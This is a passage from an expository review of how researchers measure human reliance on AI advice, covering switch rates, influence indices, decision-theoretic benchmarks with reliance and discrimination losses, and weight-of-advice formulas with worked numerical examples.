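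Suppose an AI answers seven of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person follows it on seven and overrides it on three. The person gets all ten right if the overrides fall on the AI's three errors, but only four right if they fall on correct advice. Knowing how often people follow an AI therefore gives only a range for their accuracy, here 40% to 100%.

The same accuracy can also come from different behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow this AI at random half the time and are right in 50% of cases. One explanation makes them follow it in only 30% of cases, and the AI is right in all of those. Another makes them follow it in 90% of cases, and all their overrides are mistakes. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%.

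To separate these cases, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a quality score, Q, which measures where a person's accuracy falls between the worst (0) and best (1) possible given how often they follow the AI. The person in the 100-trial example follows the AI in 86 trials and overrides it in 14. With 14 overrides, accuracy could range from 66% to 94%. It is 74%, so Q is (74 − 66) ÷ (94 − 66), or 0.29. When people follow an AI more often than it is right, as in this example, Q equals the share of overrides that were correct, which is four out of 14.

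Q depends on the AI's accuracy, although Schoeffer and colleagues say that it does not and that it therefore allows comparisons between studies. If someone overrides an 80%-accurate AI at random, the AI will be wrong in about 20% of those cases, giving a Q of about 0.2. With a 60%-accurate AI, Q would be about 0.4. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate a Q of 0.22 to 0.29 for one earlier experiment and 0.50 to 0.53 for another, but random overriding would have produced about 0.33 in the first and 0.43 in the second. Participants in the second experiment still did better, but part of the difference arises because their AI was wrong more often.

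They also define overreliance in yet another way, as following the AI in a larger share of cases than it gets right. The person in the example overrelies by this definition, since they followed the AI in 86% of cases and it was right in 80%, even though ten of their 14 overrides rejected correct advice.

Small samples are also a problem because people can beat the AI by luck. If seven of an AI's ten recommendations are right and someone follows seven of the ten at random, that person will be more accurate than the AI 18% of the time.

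### Agreement and influence among clinicians

Campagner and colleagues applied many measures to four medical studies, which by their count cover 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. All four studies used a sequential design. Most of the AI systems were simulated, and the researchers set how often the advice was right.

| Study | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Agreement rate | Changes to the AI's answer, per 100 recommendations | Influence index |
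|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 81% | 7 | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 79% | 10 | 0.18 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 78% | 72% | 19 | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 71% | 3 | 0.00 |

The final diagnosis matched the AI's about equally often in the X-ray and MRI studies, but the orthopaedists reading X-rays changed to the AI's answer six times as often as the radiologists reading MRI scans. The radiologists were right in 79% of cases before they saw any advice, and the AI was right in 80%, so much of their agreement with the AI preceded the advice. The endoscopy study had the highest agreement rate, but the AI's influence there was the second lowest. However, the X-ray result comes from only seven people and 12 images, and most of the data in any overall figure comes from the endoscopy study.

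The influence index compares agreement before and after the advice, corrected for agreement by chance. Two readers who each call 90% of scans healthy, independently of one another, will agree on 82% of them. The correction sets this chance level to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. If both answers were equally common in the 100-trial example, chance agreement would be 50%. The initial agreement of 60% would then become 0.20 and the final 86% would become 0.72, and the influence index would be the difference, 0.52.

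The MRI figure of zero is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, in which every subgroup of radiologists has a positive index, from 0.03 to 0.18. Either way, the influence was small. The index also doesn't measure whether the AI was right, so an AI that led people into errors could score as high as one that corrected their mistakes.

Campagner and colleagues measure good and bad influence with two odds ratios. Automation bias, as they define it, compares right answers given up with right answers kept. Self-anchoring bias compares wrong answers kept with wrong answers corrected. Values above 1 mean that the harmful response was more common. The radiologists had a self-anchoring bias of 6.94 and an automation bias of only 0.02. They kept a wrong diagnosis about seven times as often as they accepted the AI's correction, and they almost never gave up a right diagnosis on its advice.

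Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, analysed the same group of studies and found a similar reluctance to switch. When the AI contradicted them, clinicians changed their diagnosis in 28% of cases, ranging from 13% for MRI scans to 44% for X-rays. They conclude that failing to use good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice.

#### The case against conditional rates

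RAIR, RSR and the switch rate are conditional rates, calculated only from trials that meet some condition, such as a wrong initial answer. Campagner and colleagues argue that such rates are harder to interpret than odds ratios or rates over all trials, and less precise because they use fewer trials. Their odds ratios use all trials.

The first objection has some merit. "The advice fixed 20 decisions in 100 and spoiled six" is easier to understand than a RAIR of 0.67 and an RSR of 0.40, and more useful to someone deciding whether to buy the system. But those counts depend on how often the person and the AI make mistakes, so they are a worse measure of how the person responds to advice.

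The objection about precision doesn't hold up. In the example, the automation bias formula gives (6 ÷ 94) ÷ (4 ÷ 96), or 1.53. Leaving out the other 90 trials and dividing six by four gives 1.50. Those 90 trials contain no information about what the person does when wrong advice meets a right answer, so including them cannot make the estimate more certain. By the approximation that Cabitza and colleagues use, the variance of the logarithm of this odds ratio is 0.44. For the plain odds of six to four, it is 0.42. (Campagner and colleagues also write that automation bias equals 1 when RSR is 0. By their formula, it equals 1 when RSR is 0.5.)

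Campagner and colleagues have a stronger argument for including initial agreements, which is that advice can still change people's confidence. Their "appropriate reliance" score counts an agreement as a success if confidence rises when the person and the advice are both right, or falls when both are wrong. The score therefore depends heavily on confidence ratings. The person in the 100-trial example would score 24% if their confidence never changed after an agreement and 84% if it always moved in the right direction. An agreement also counts as a failure if a radiologist is right and already completely confident, because their confidence cannot rise.

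A further score, "appropriate influence", subtracts the appropriate reliance expected by chance if confidence were equally likely to rise or fall. It was negative in three of the four studies and lowest for MRI scans, at −0.59. The radiologists ignored a lot of good advice, but clinicians who left their confidence rating unchanged would also have lowered the score.

The results also vary between papers. Campagner and colleagues report an overall appropriate reliance of 0.51, while Cabitza and colleagues report 0.28 using the same formula. How they averaged the studies does not fully explain the difference, because the two papers also disagree on heart traces alone, giving 0.52 and 0.17. Until someone explains this, simple counts of who switched and whether it helped are safer to use.

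### The mix of cases

Changing the cases can also change RAIR and RSR. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used a sequential design and asked 46 people in the UK to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever from a list of symptoms. The instructions described colds as extremely common and dengue as very rare in Europe.

Each participant worked with two models, seeing 60 patients with each. The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of cases of all three diseases. For the other, they removed 95% of the cold and influenza cases from the training data, so it diagnosed dengue far too often. They then selected patients so that each model was right exactly half the time. A difference in reliance therefore couldn't come from a difference in accuracy on the patients that participants saw.

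| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR | 0.58 | 0.75 |

With the balanced model, participants corrected 55% of their wrong answers after right advice and gave up 42% of their right answers after wrong advice. With the unbalanced model, they corrected 12% and gave up 25%. The higher RSR might look like better judgement, but participants were now more likely to change their answer when the AI was wrong than when it was right. (With three diseases to choose from, some of them may have changed to a diagnosis that the AI hadn't suggested.)

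Von Felten and colleagues think that participants noticed the bias towards dengue and stopped listening. The selection of patients probably contributed too. A model that mostly diagnoses dengue is right mostly when the patient has dengue, so the trials behind the RAIR of 0.12 must have included many dengue patients. Participants had just read that dengue was very rare in Europe, so they had good reason to reject that diagnosis, even though rejecting it counted as underreliance when it was correct. The RAIR of 0.12 therefore partly measures how willing people were to diagnose a rare disease, and it would have been different with other patients.

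The experiment also casts doubt on treating the initial answer as what the person would have said without the AI, as RAIR and RSR do. As participants worked through the patients with the unbalanced model, they chose dengue more and more often before seeing the AI's diagnosis, apparently because they had picked up the model's bias from earlier trials. If that bias leads someone to give the AI's answer before seeing it, the trial drops out of both scores, even though the AI influenced the answer. Only a comparison group that never saw the AI's advice would reveal this influence.

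## Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

People who take an AI's advice often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. But researchers often find that most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less. Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman start from this puzzle in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

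The same puzzle appears in the 100-trial example. The person gets 74 answers right, fewer than the AI's 80, yet in 16 of their 26 errors they give the same wrong answer as the AI.

Counting errors is a poor way to judge how well people rely on AI, because some errors are unavoidable. Someone who followed the AI every time would make 20 errors, all by accepting wrong advice, and would still do better than the person in the example. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) object in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that counting "incorrect switches" means judging people on information they did not have.

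Guo and colleagues compare people with an imaginary decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. This comparison makes it possible to calculate what Fok and Weld call strategy-graded reliance.

### The baseline and the benchmark

The rational decision-maker sees the case, the person's initial answer and the AI's answer, and must choose one of the two answers. It also knows how often each is right in cases that look like this one.

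Suppose the AI in the 100-trial example shows whether it is confident or unsure. The table covers the 40 trials in which the person initially disagrees with the AI.

| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI right | Person right | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 28 | 26 | 2 | AI |
| Unsure | 12 | 4 | 8 | Person |

The rational baseline is the best possible score with a fixed rule, either always using the person's answer or always using the AI's. In this example it is 80, which comes from always following the AI. The rational benchmark is the best possible score when choosing case by case. The rational decision-maker follows the AI when it is confident and the person when the AI is unsure, which gives 26 + 8 = 34 right answers in the disagreements. Adding the 50 trials in which both were right from the start brings the benchmark to 84.

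Let S(H) be the payoff from using the human's answer, S(A) the payoff from using the AI's answer, v the information available in a case, and E an average over cases.

baseline = max(E[S(H)], E[S(A)])

benchmark = E[max(E[S(H) | v], E[S(A) | v])]

The baseline is the score from always using the source that is better overall, while the benchmark is the score from using the better source for each kind of case. The difference between them, four right answers in the example, is the most that anyone could gain by using both sources instead of just the better one.

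The benchmark is lower than the 90 right answers someone would get by choosing the right side in every disagreement. The rational decision-maker can't use the available information to tell the AI's two confident errors from its 26 confident right answers, and so accepts the errors too.

This largely resolves the puzzle. The rational decision-maker makes 16 errors, 12 of which match wrong advice. The traditional rates from the previous section would be 60% for overreliance and 5% for underreliance, even though it could not have done better with the information it had.

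### Separating two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues call the switch rate the reliance level. The appropriate reliance level is the rational decision-maker's, which is 28 ÷ 40, or 70%. Anyone above that level overrelies and anyone below it underrelies. The person in the example has a reliance level of 65%, so they underrely slightly. Following the AI in two more disagreements would bring them to 70%, but it would add at most two right answers, and they are ten short of the benchmark.

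To find out what else went wrong, the method asks how well a rational decision-maker would do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. At 65%, it can follow the AI in 26 disagreements. It would choose 26 of the 28 in which the AI is confident and use the person's answer in the rest. Its expected score is then:

50 + 26 × (26 ÷ 28) + 2 × (2 ÷ 28) + 8 = 82.3

The gap between the benchmark and this score is due to following the AI too much or too little. The gap between this score and the person's is due to following it in the wrong cases. Both gaps are divided by the possible gain from combining the two sources.

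reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the observed reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the observed reliance level − observed score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In the example, the reliance loss is (84 − 82.3) ÷ 4, or about 0.43, and the discrimination loss is (82.3 − 74) ÷ 4, or about 2.07. The person's main problem is choosing when to follow the AI. Someone who followed it in a random 65% of disagreements would get 73 answers right on average, only one fewer than this person got.

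Measuring the loss in payoffs can show that one deviation from appropriate reliance is worse than another of the same size. If the rational decision-maker had to follow the AI in 65% of disagreements instead of 70%, it would stop following the AI in two cases where the AI is almost certainly right, and would lose 1.7 right answers on average. If it had to follow the AI in 75%, it would start following it in two cases where the AI is right a third of the time, and would lose only 0.7. Both levels are five points away from the appropriate one, but underreliance reduces the number of right answers by more than twice as much here.

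The two losses can still mislead. Someone who always follows the AI has a discrimination loss of zero, because at 100% reliance there is no choice about which cases to follow it in. A low discrimination loss therefore does not necessarily reflect good judgement. The larger loss also does not always indicate what to change. If the person in the example could not learn to use the AI's confidence, their best strategy would be to follow it every time and get 80 right, even though this counts as overreliance. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a change that reduces one loss will probably affect the other.

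Dividing by the possible gain also makes the losses sensitive to small changes in the example. Suppose the AI were right in 25 of the 28 confident disagreements and five of the 12 unsure ones. The benchmark would fall to 82 and the possible gain to two. The person's total loss would rise from 2.5 to 4, even though they behaved exactly the same way and fell short of the benchmark by eight answers instead of ten. If the AI's confidence didn't help in choosing between the two answers, the possible gain would be zero and neither loss would be defined. Researchers can avoid this problem by also reporting the losses as numbers of right answers, which are 1.7 and 8.3 in the original example.

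### Reanalysing three experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. The first comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), in which online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The AI was correct on 87% of the reviews, while people without help did little better than chance. Showing people the AI's verdict raised their accuracy by about 21% in relative terms, and also telling them how accurate the AI was brought the increase to about 46%.

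The reanalysis covered five groups that saw the AI's verdict. Always following the AI would have beaten all five, and even a rational decision-maker limited to the participants' reliance levels. The benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline, so the participants had little chance of doing better than the AI. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI together can outperform either alone. Lai and Tan, however, aimed to improve human decisions while leaving people in control.

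An AI's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how useful it is as an advisor. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's signal on its own from its joint value with what the human knows, and argues that the joint value is usually the relevant one for AI assistance. In the hotel experiment, the AI's signal was valuable, but the human answers added almost nothing to it.

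Guo and colleagues also found that telling participants the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting important words in the review, with a similar reliance loss. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognize when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. This is hard to accept, because participants saw the same figure with every review and could not use it to work out which verdicts were wrong. The advised participants also never gave an initial answer. The reanalysis instead models the human answer as a draw from people's judgments of the same review, so it cannot identify when a particular participant changed their mind.

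The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test. The researchers chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, and people who had its advice did better than people or the AI alone. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve results further. The researchers suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much, because decisions got better with explanations when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

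The reanalysis found that participants followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is right, making people generally more sceptical of the AI would help little, and explanations should instead help them recognise the questions it is likely to get wrong.

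In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction from the start, and the other made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, the group that predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first may therefore have improved how often people followed the AI without helping them choose when to follow it.

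This is the least secure of the three results. People who saw the AI's prediction from the start gave no initial answer, so Guo and colleagues had to use a model to infer their disagreements with it. Guo and colleagues also say that a second way of estimating the benchmark supports all their conclusions, but they describe that check as showing a better reliance loss for the group that saw the prediction from the start. This may be a wording error, but as written it contradicts the main result.

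#### How much hindsight does the benchmark contain?

The second estimate matters because the method requires knowing how often each answer is right in similar cases, and with long texts or detailed profiles, hardly any two cases are alike. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark.

They calculate the upper bound by treating the experimental data as everything there is to know. If each case is unique, the rational decision-maker then knows which answer was right. In the 100-trial example, this would raise the benchmark from 84 to 90 right answers and the appropriate reliance level from 70% to 75%. A rational decision-maker limited to 65% reliance would get 86 right, so the person would lose four right answers from reliance and 12 from discrimination, instead of 1.7 and 8.3. Part of that larger discrimination loss comes from differences between cases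 that nobody could have seen.

For the lower bound, a computer sorts similar cases into groups, and the rational decision-maker knows only how often each answer is right within a group. Guo and colleagues test the grouping on data they held back, to check that it doesn't just fit the data used to create it.

Their main analyses use the upper bound, which reintroduces the hindsight they wanted to avoid. This matters most for re-arrests, which depend partly on events nobody can predict, and less for LSAT questions, which a good enough reasoner could work out. The LSAT result also held with the lower bound, so the conclusion that discrimination was the larger problem there doesn't depend on hindsight alone.

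#### Newer evidence from ten datasets

*Beyond AI advice* separates the same two problems with a different model and finds that both matter. Its ten datasets include data from all three research teams, although the Bansal data come from a different task, judging whether book and beer reviews were positive. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

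In these disagreements, the advice was right more often than wrong (21% of all cases compared with 13%). The averages imply that people ended up right in about 52% of disagreements, while always following the AI would have made them right in about 62%. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but followed the AI too rarely to benefit from it. Underreliance probably hurt decisions more here than overreliance did in the LSAT experiment because the AI was often more accurate than the people it advised.

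The paper also tests a procedure in which people don't have to judge advice. A person and the AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The procedure worked because the AI was usually right. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

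### Does the definition ignore wrong advice?

Campagner and colleagues object that the appropriate reliance level covers only one part of appropriate reliance, adopting the AI's answer when it is right, and leaves out the other part, rejecting the answer when it is wrong.

Their summary inaccurately defines the measure as the number of correct switches divided by all cases, which would be 20% in the 100-trial example. The appropriate reliance level in that example is 70%, and it doesn't depend on what the person did. It also accounts for rejection, since a rational decision-maker who follows the AI in 70% of disagreements rejects its answer in the other 30%.

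The objection does apply to the reliance level on its own. Suppose someone follows the AI in 28 of the 40 disagreements, including all ten in which it is wrong. Their reliance level is 70%, so by the definition they neither overrely nor underrely. But they get only 68 trials right, fewer than the person in the original example.

This shows up in the discrimination loss, which is (84 − 68) ÷ 4 = 4, while the reliance loss is zero. Once the reliance level is fixed, each extra wrong answer a person accepts means one more right answer rejected. A person who follows the AI in 26 disagreements and accepts *w* wrong answers must reject 4 + *w* right ones, for a final score of 86 − 2*w*. When *w* is 6, the score is 74, as in the original example. The method therefore penalises people for accepting wrong advice, provided that researchers report both losses.

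Another weakness is that people can score above the benchmark. By the same formula, someone who followed the AI in 26 disagreements and was right to do so every time would score 86, above the supposed maximum of 84, and their discrimination loss would be negative. They might have been lucky or noticed something other than the AI's confidence, such as an error in a loan application. The benchmark is an upper limit only for people who have no information beyond what the researcher included in the model.

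### What the method requires

Researchers need to know what people would have answered without the AI, and the best evidence is an initial answer from each participant. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded initial answers, but none of the approaches they identified is decision-theoretic.

The method also needs a payoff rule, because the best decision depends on the cost of each kind of error. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of booking a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is delayed. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is delayed. With a 40% chance of delay, the flight will probably be on time, but booking loses 10 cents on average and not booking earns 2 cents. A researcher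 who paid participants by this rule but scored them on predicting delays would penalise them for making the best decision.

Finally, researchers have to specify what information participants had and make sure they had it. The benchmark of 84 is calculated for a person who knows that the AI was right in only a third of the disagreements in which it was unsure. If participants weren't told this and had no feedback to learn it from, some of their discrimination loss comes from missing information rather than poor judgement.

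Many experiments don't meet this condition. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which concluded that people's decisions were flawed. Only ten of the 39 gave at least one group of participants enough information to work out the best decision. In a version of the flight example, participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time and that each mistake costs them 50 cents, but not how often flights are delayed. If they follow more wrong advice when the AI gives explanations, the researchers can report that difference but cannot conclude that the explanations caused overreliance.

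Even with enough information, people can make several kinds of error that the discrimination loss doesn't separate. According to Hullman and colleagues, they can start with wrong beliefs about how common delays are, misread the display, revise their beliefs too much or too little, or choose the wrong action given what they believe. A clearer display would help with misreading but might do nothing for the other errors.

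The original method also assumes that people choose between two answers. That works for granting or refusing a loan, but someone estimating the probability of default can choose a number in between. If the person's estimate is 40%, the AI's is 80% and the true probability is 60%, the midpoint is better than either estimate, so a benchmark that allows only those two would be too low.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, remove this restriction. Their rational decision-maker can use the available information to choose any permitted answer. They measure how much a new piece of information could improve on decisions based on the information people already use. In their experiment, people's performance improved more when the AI's predictions contained more information that was missing from human decisions.

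## Weight of advice for numerical estimates

People who estimate a number can settle on a value between their own answer and the AI's. Someone who expects a delivery to take 80 minutes and then sees an AI estimate of 120 might settle on 90. Weight of advice is that change as a fraction of the distance between the initial estimate and the advice.

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

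If a person first estimates 80, receives advice of 120, and changes their estimate to 90, the weight of advice is (90 − 80) ÷ (120 − 80), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person kept their initial estimate, 1 means they adopted the advice, and 0.5 means they chose the midpoint between the two.

For yes-or-no questions, the average weight of advice equals the switch rate. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0 in the 100-trial example, each disagreement has a weight of 1 when the person switches to the AI's answer and 0 when they don't. The average over the 40 disagreements is 0.65, which is also the switch rate. The weight is undefined for the 60 initial agreements because the formula would divide by zero.

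Like the switch rate, weight of advice requires an initial estimate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that this estimate makes it possible to distinguish people who moved towards a model's prediction from people who were already close to it.

### Early results with human advisors

In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a judgement task, then stopped giving feedback and offered advice instead. Participants took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, but even experienced participants took some advice from novices. Harvey and Fischer concluded that people are reluctant to reject help completely. On average, estimates moved 20–30% of the way to the advice. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), participants could tell good advice from poor advice but gave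 both less weight than their own opinion.

The figures for both experiments come from *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), which then tested how much weight students gave to their peers' advice. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. Before giving their final estimates, they saw each question again with their own first estimate and another student's, which a computer had picked at random from a pool of 50. They earned a bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average.

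The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. The advisors were slightly more accurate than the students, with a mean error of 50 years compared with 56. Students who knew more gave the advice less weight (0.20) than those who knew less (0.33). Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. Even this limited use of advice reduced the students' mean error from 56 to 45 years.

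A weight of about 0.3 doesn't always improve accuracy that much. In another of Yaniv's studies, the computer created advice by shifting each student's estimate by a number of years, half the time towards the truth and half the time away from it. Average weights ranged from 0.23 to 0.38, depending on how far the advice was from the estimate and how much the students knew, but the students' mean error fell only from 65.6 to 63.4 years. Like the switch rate, weight of advice measures how much people use advice, not whether it helps them. Yaniv therefore also reported separate weights for helpful and unhelpful advice. Among the more knowledgeable students, for example, advice at an intermediate distance received a weight of 0.33 if it pointed towards the truth and 0.23 if it pointed away.

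### Moving away from the advice

Some researchers calculate the weight from absolute distances, ignoring direction. Campagner and colleagues include this version in their list of reliance measures:

absolute weight of advice = |final − initial| ÷ |advice − initial|

If the person who expected a delivery in 80 minutes lowers their estimate to 70 after seeing the AI's estimate of 120, the original formula gives −0.25. The absolute version gives 0.25, the same as if the person had moved up to 90, so someone who distrusts the AI enough to move away from its advice seems to rely on it.

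Campagner and colleagues also list a measure of the weight people give their own estimate, |advice − final| ÷ |advice − initial|. This weight and the weight of advice add up to 1 only if the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice, so calculating both would reveal final estimates outside that range. For an initial estimate of 80 and advice of 120, the weight of advice is 0.25 whether the final estimate is 90 or 70, but the weight on the person's own estimate is 0.75 for 90 and 1.25 for 70. Over 95% of the final estimates in Yaniv's first study were between the initial estimate and the advice, so the choice of formula would have made little difference there.

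Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, use a third version, which they take from Lee and others (2022):

normalised weight = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The result is always between 0 and 1, which is convenient for statistical tests. But moving away from the advice still counts as reliance. The drop from 80 to 70 scores 10 ÷ (50 + 10), or 0.17. Oddly, if someone's initial estimate equals the advice and they then change their estimate, the score is 0.5 whether they move by one minute or by an hour.

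### Advice close to the initial estimate

The original formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate and unstable when the two are close. If someone's initial estimate is 100, the advice is 101 and the final estimate is 105, the weight is 5 ÷ 1, or 5. If the same person has a weight of 0.3 in 19 other trials, this one trial raises their average from 0.3 to 0.54.

Researchers often set weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, so that the 5 becomes 1 and the average falls to 0.34. This can introduce a bias of its own. Suppose someone ignores the AI but is unsure of their answer. On two tasks they first estimate 100, receive advice of 104, and then give final estimates of 98 and 102. The weights are −0.5 and 0.5, which correctly average 0. After the adjustment they are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25, so the AI appears to have had some influence. Rosbach and colleagues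 warn that limiting the weights in this way can pull the average towards the centre.

Another option is to leave out trials in which the advice was very close to the initial estimate, but people use such advice too. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found in six experiments that people often kept their initial estimate when the advice was near it, but became more confident, especially when the advice was closer. Weight of advice misses this effect because these trials are either scored as 0 or left out.

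Yaniv found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate, at least among people who know the subject, but compared only three broad categories of distance. Schultze and colleagues measured distance continuously and found a curve, with low weights for both very near and very distant advice. People still moved their estimates by more units as distance grew. In Yaniv's second study, more knowledgeable students gave weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17 to advice that was on average 24, 50 and 94 years away, which correspond to shifts of roughly 8, 14 and 16 years.

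This complicates comparisons between advisors. If an AI's estimates tend to be further from people's own than a human expert's are, people may give the AI's advice less weight even if they respond the same way to both advisors at any given distance.

### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

An average weight of 0.5 may mean that everyone chose the midpoint, or that half the participants adopted the advice and the other half ignored it. Real data often contain a mixture of these responses. In Yaniv's first study, the mean weight was 0.27. After rounding to one decimal place, 58% of the individual weights were between 0 and 0.3, 20% were between 0.4 and 0.6, and 22% were 0.7 or more.

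According to Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, weights typically cluster in three places: at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Their model treats advice-taking as two steps. The person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only those who compromise then choose a weight between 0 and 1. The average weight is therefore:

average weight = share who adopt + share who compromise × their average weight

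If 50% of people decline the advice, 20% adopt it and 30% compromise with an average weight of 0.4, the overall average is 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the share who adopt doubled to 40% and the share who decline fell to 30%, the average would rise to 0.52, even though the people who compromise behaved as before. The model separately estimates how factors such as distance or the advisor's competence affect each step.

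#### Fitting one weight to many trials

Regression offers a different way around the unstable ratios. Rearranging the definition gives:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × initial estimate + *w* × advice

The researcher can also use regression to find the single *w* that best predicts all the final estimates, instead of averaging the weights from each trial. In the simplest version, the result is a weighted average of the individual weights, with each counted in proportion to the square of the distance between the initial estimate and the advice. The delivery example has a weight of 0.25 and a distance of 40, and the unstable trial has a weight of 5 and a distance of 1. The plain average of the two weights is 2.63. The regression weight is (0.25 × 1,600 + 5 × 1) ÷ 1,601, or 0.25, so the unstable trial has almost no effect.

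Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend regressions that also allow the weights to vary. Unlike a single ratio, regression can handle several advisors at once. But trials where the advice is far from the initial estimate dominate the result, and people may treat such advice differently. If the advice and the initial estimates are correlated because the person and the AI have the same information, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the final estimate. A single regression weight also can't distinguish people who compromise from a mixture of people who adopt the advice and people who ignore it.

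### How much weight does the advice deserve?

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out the best weight for estimates that are unbiased, meaning right on average, and have independent errors. Let the person's errors have variance *P*² and the AI's have variance *A*², so that *P* and *A* are the standard deviations. If the AI's advice receives weight *w*, the variance of the final estimate's error is:

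(1 − *w*)² *P*² + *w*² *A*²

This is smallest where its slope with respect to *w* is zero, which means that (1 − *w*) *P*² = *w* *A*². Solving for *w* gives:

best weight = *P*² ÷ (*P*² + *A*²)

If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. If the standard deviation of errors is 20 for the person and 10 for the AI, the best weight is 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 0.8. The table shows how much error other weights would produce.

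| Weight given to the AI | Standard deviation of the final error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10.0 |

A weight of 0.3, which is typical for human advice, removes more than half of the avoidable error. Always choosing the midpoint, a weight of 0.5, would be worse here than adopting the AI's estimate, although researchers often treat 0.5 as the rational weight.

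The formula also shows that two people with the same average weight of 0.5 can differ in accuracy. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent and each have a standard deviation of 10, always taking the midpoint reduces the standard deviation of the final error to 7.1. Adopting the AI's estimate half the time and ignoring it the other half leaves it at 10, unless the person can tell which estimate is better.

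People rarely know exactly how accurate they are compared with the AI. Bednarik and Schultze model someone who overrates their own relative accuracy by a factor of three. In the example, the AI's error variance is a quarter of the person's, but this person would think it was three quarters. They would give the AI a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8, and their final errors would have a standard deviation of 10.3. That is better than taking the midpoint but slightly worse than using the AI's estimate alone.

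Yaniv calculated the best weight for each question by finding the combination closest to the right answer. These weights averaged 0.44, compared with the 0.27 that students gave. This method requires knowing the right answers, whereas the formula needs only the typical size of each side's errors. Adding the difference, 0.17, to every weight would have reduced the students' errors by only a few per cent, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

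#### When the errors are related

A person and an AI that use the same information may make similar mistakes. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the variance of the final error gains the term 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rPA*, and the best weight becomes:

best weight = (*P*² − *rPA*) ÷ (*P*² + *A*² − 2*rPA*)

If the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the AI's have one of 10, a correlation of 0.25 between their errors raises the best weight on the AI's estimate from 0.8 to 0.875. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, so the person's estimate adds nothing to the AI's.

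Above that, the best weight is greater than 1, which means moving past the advice. Suppose the person and the AI always err in the same direction and the person's error is always twice as large. If the true value is 100 and the AI estimates 110, the person estimates 120. Someone who knew this pattern would give the advice a weight of 2 and arrive at 120 + 2 × (110 − 120) = 100. A researcher who capped weights at 1 would miss this adjustment.

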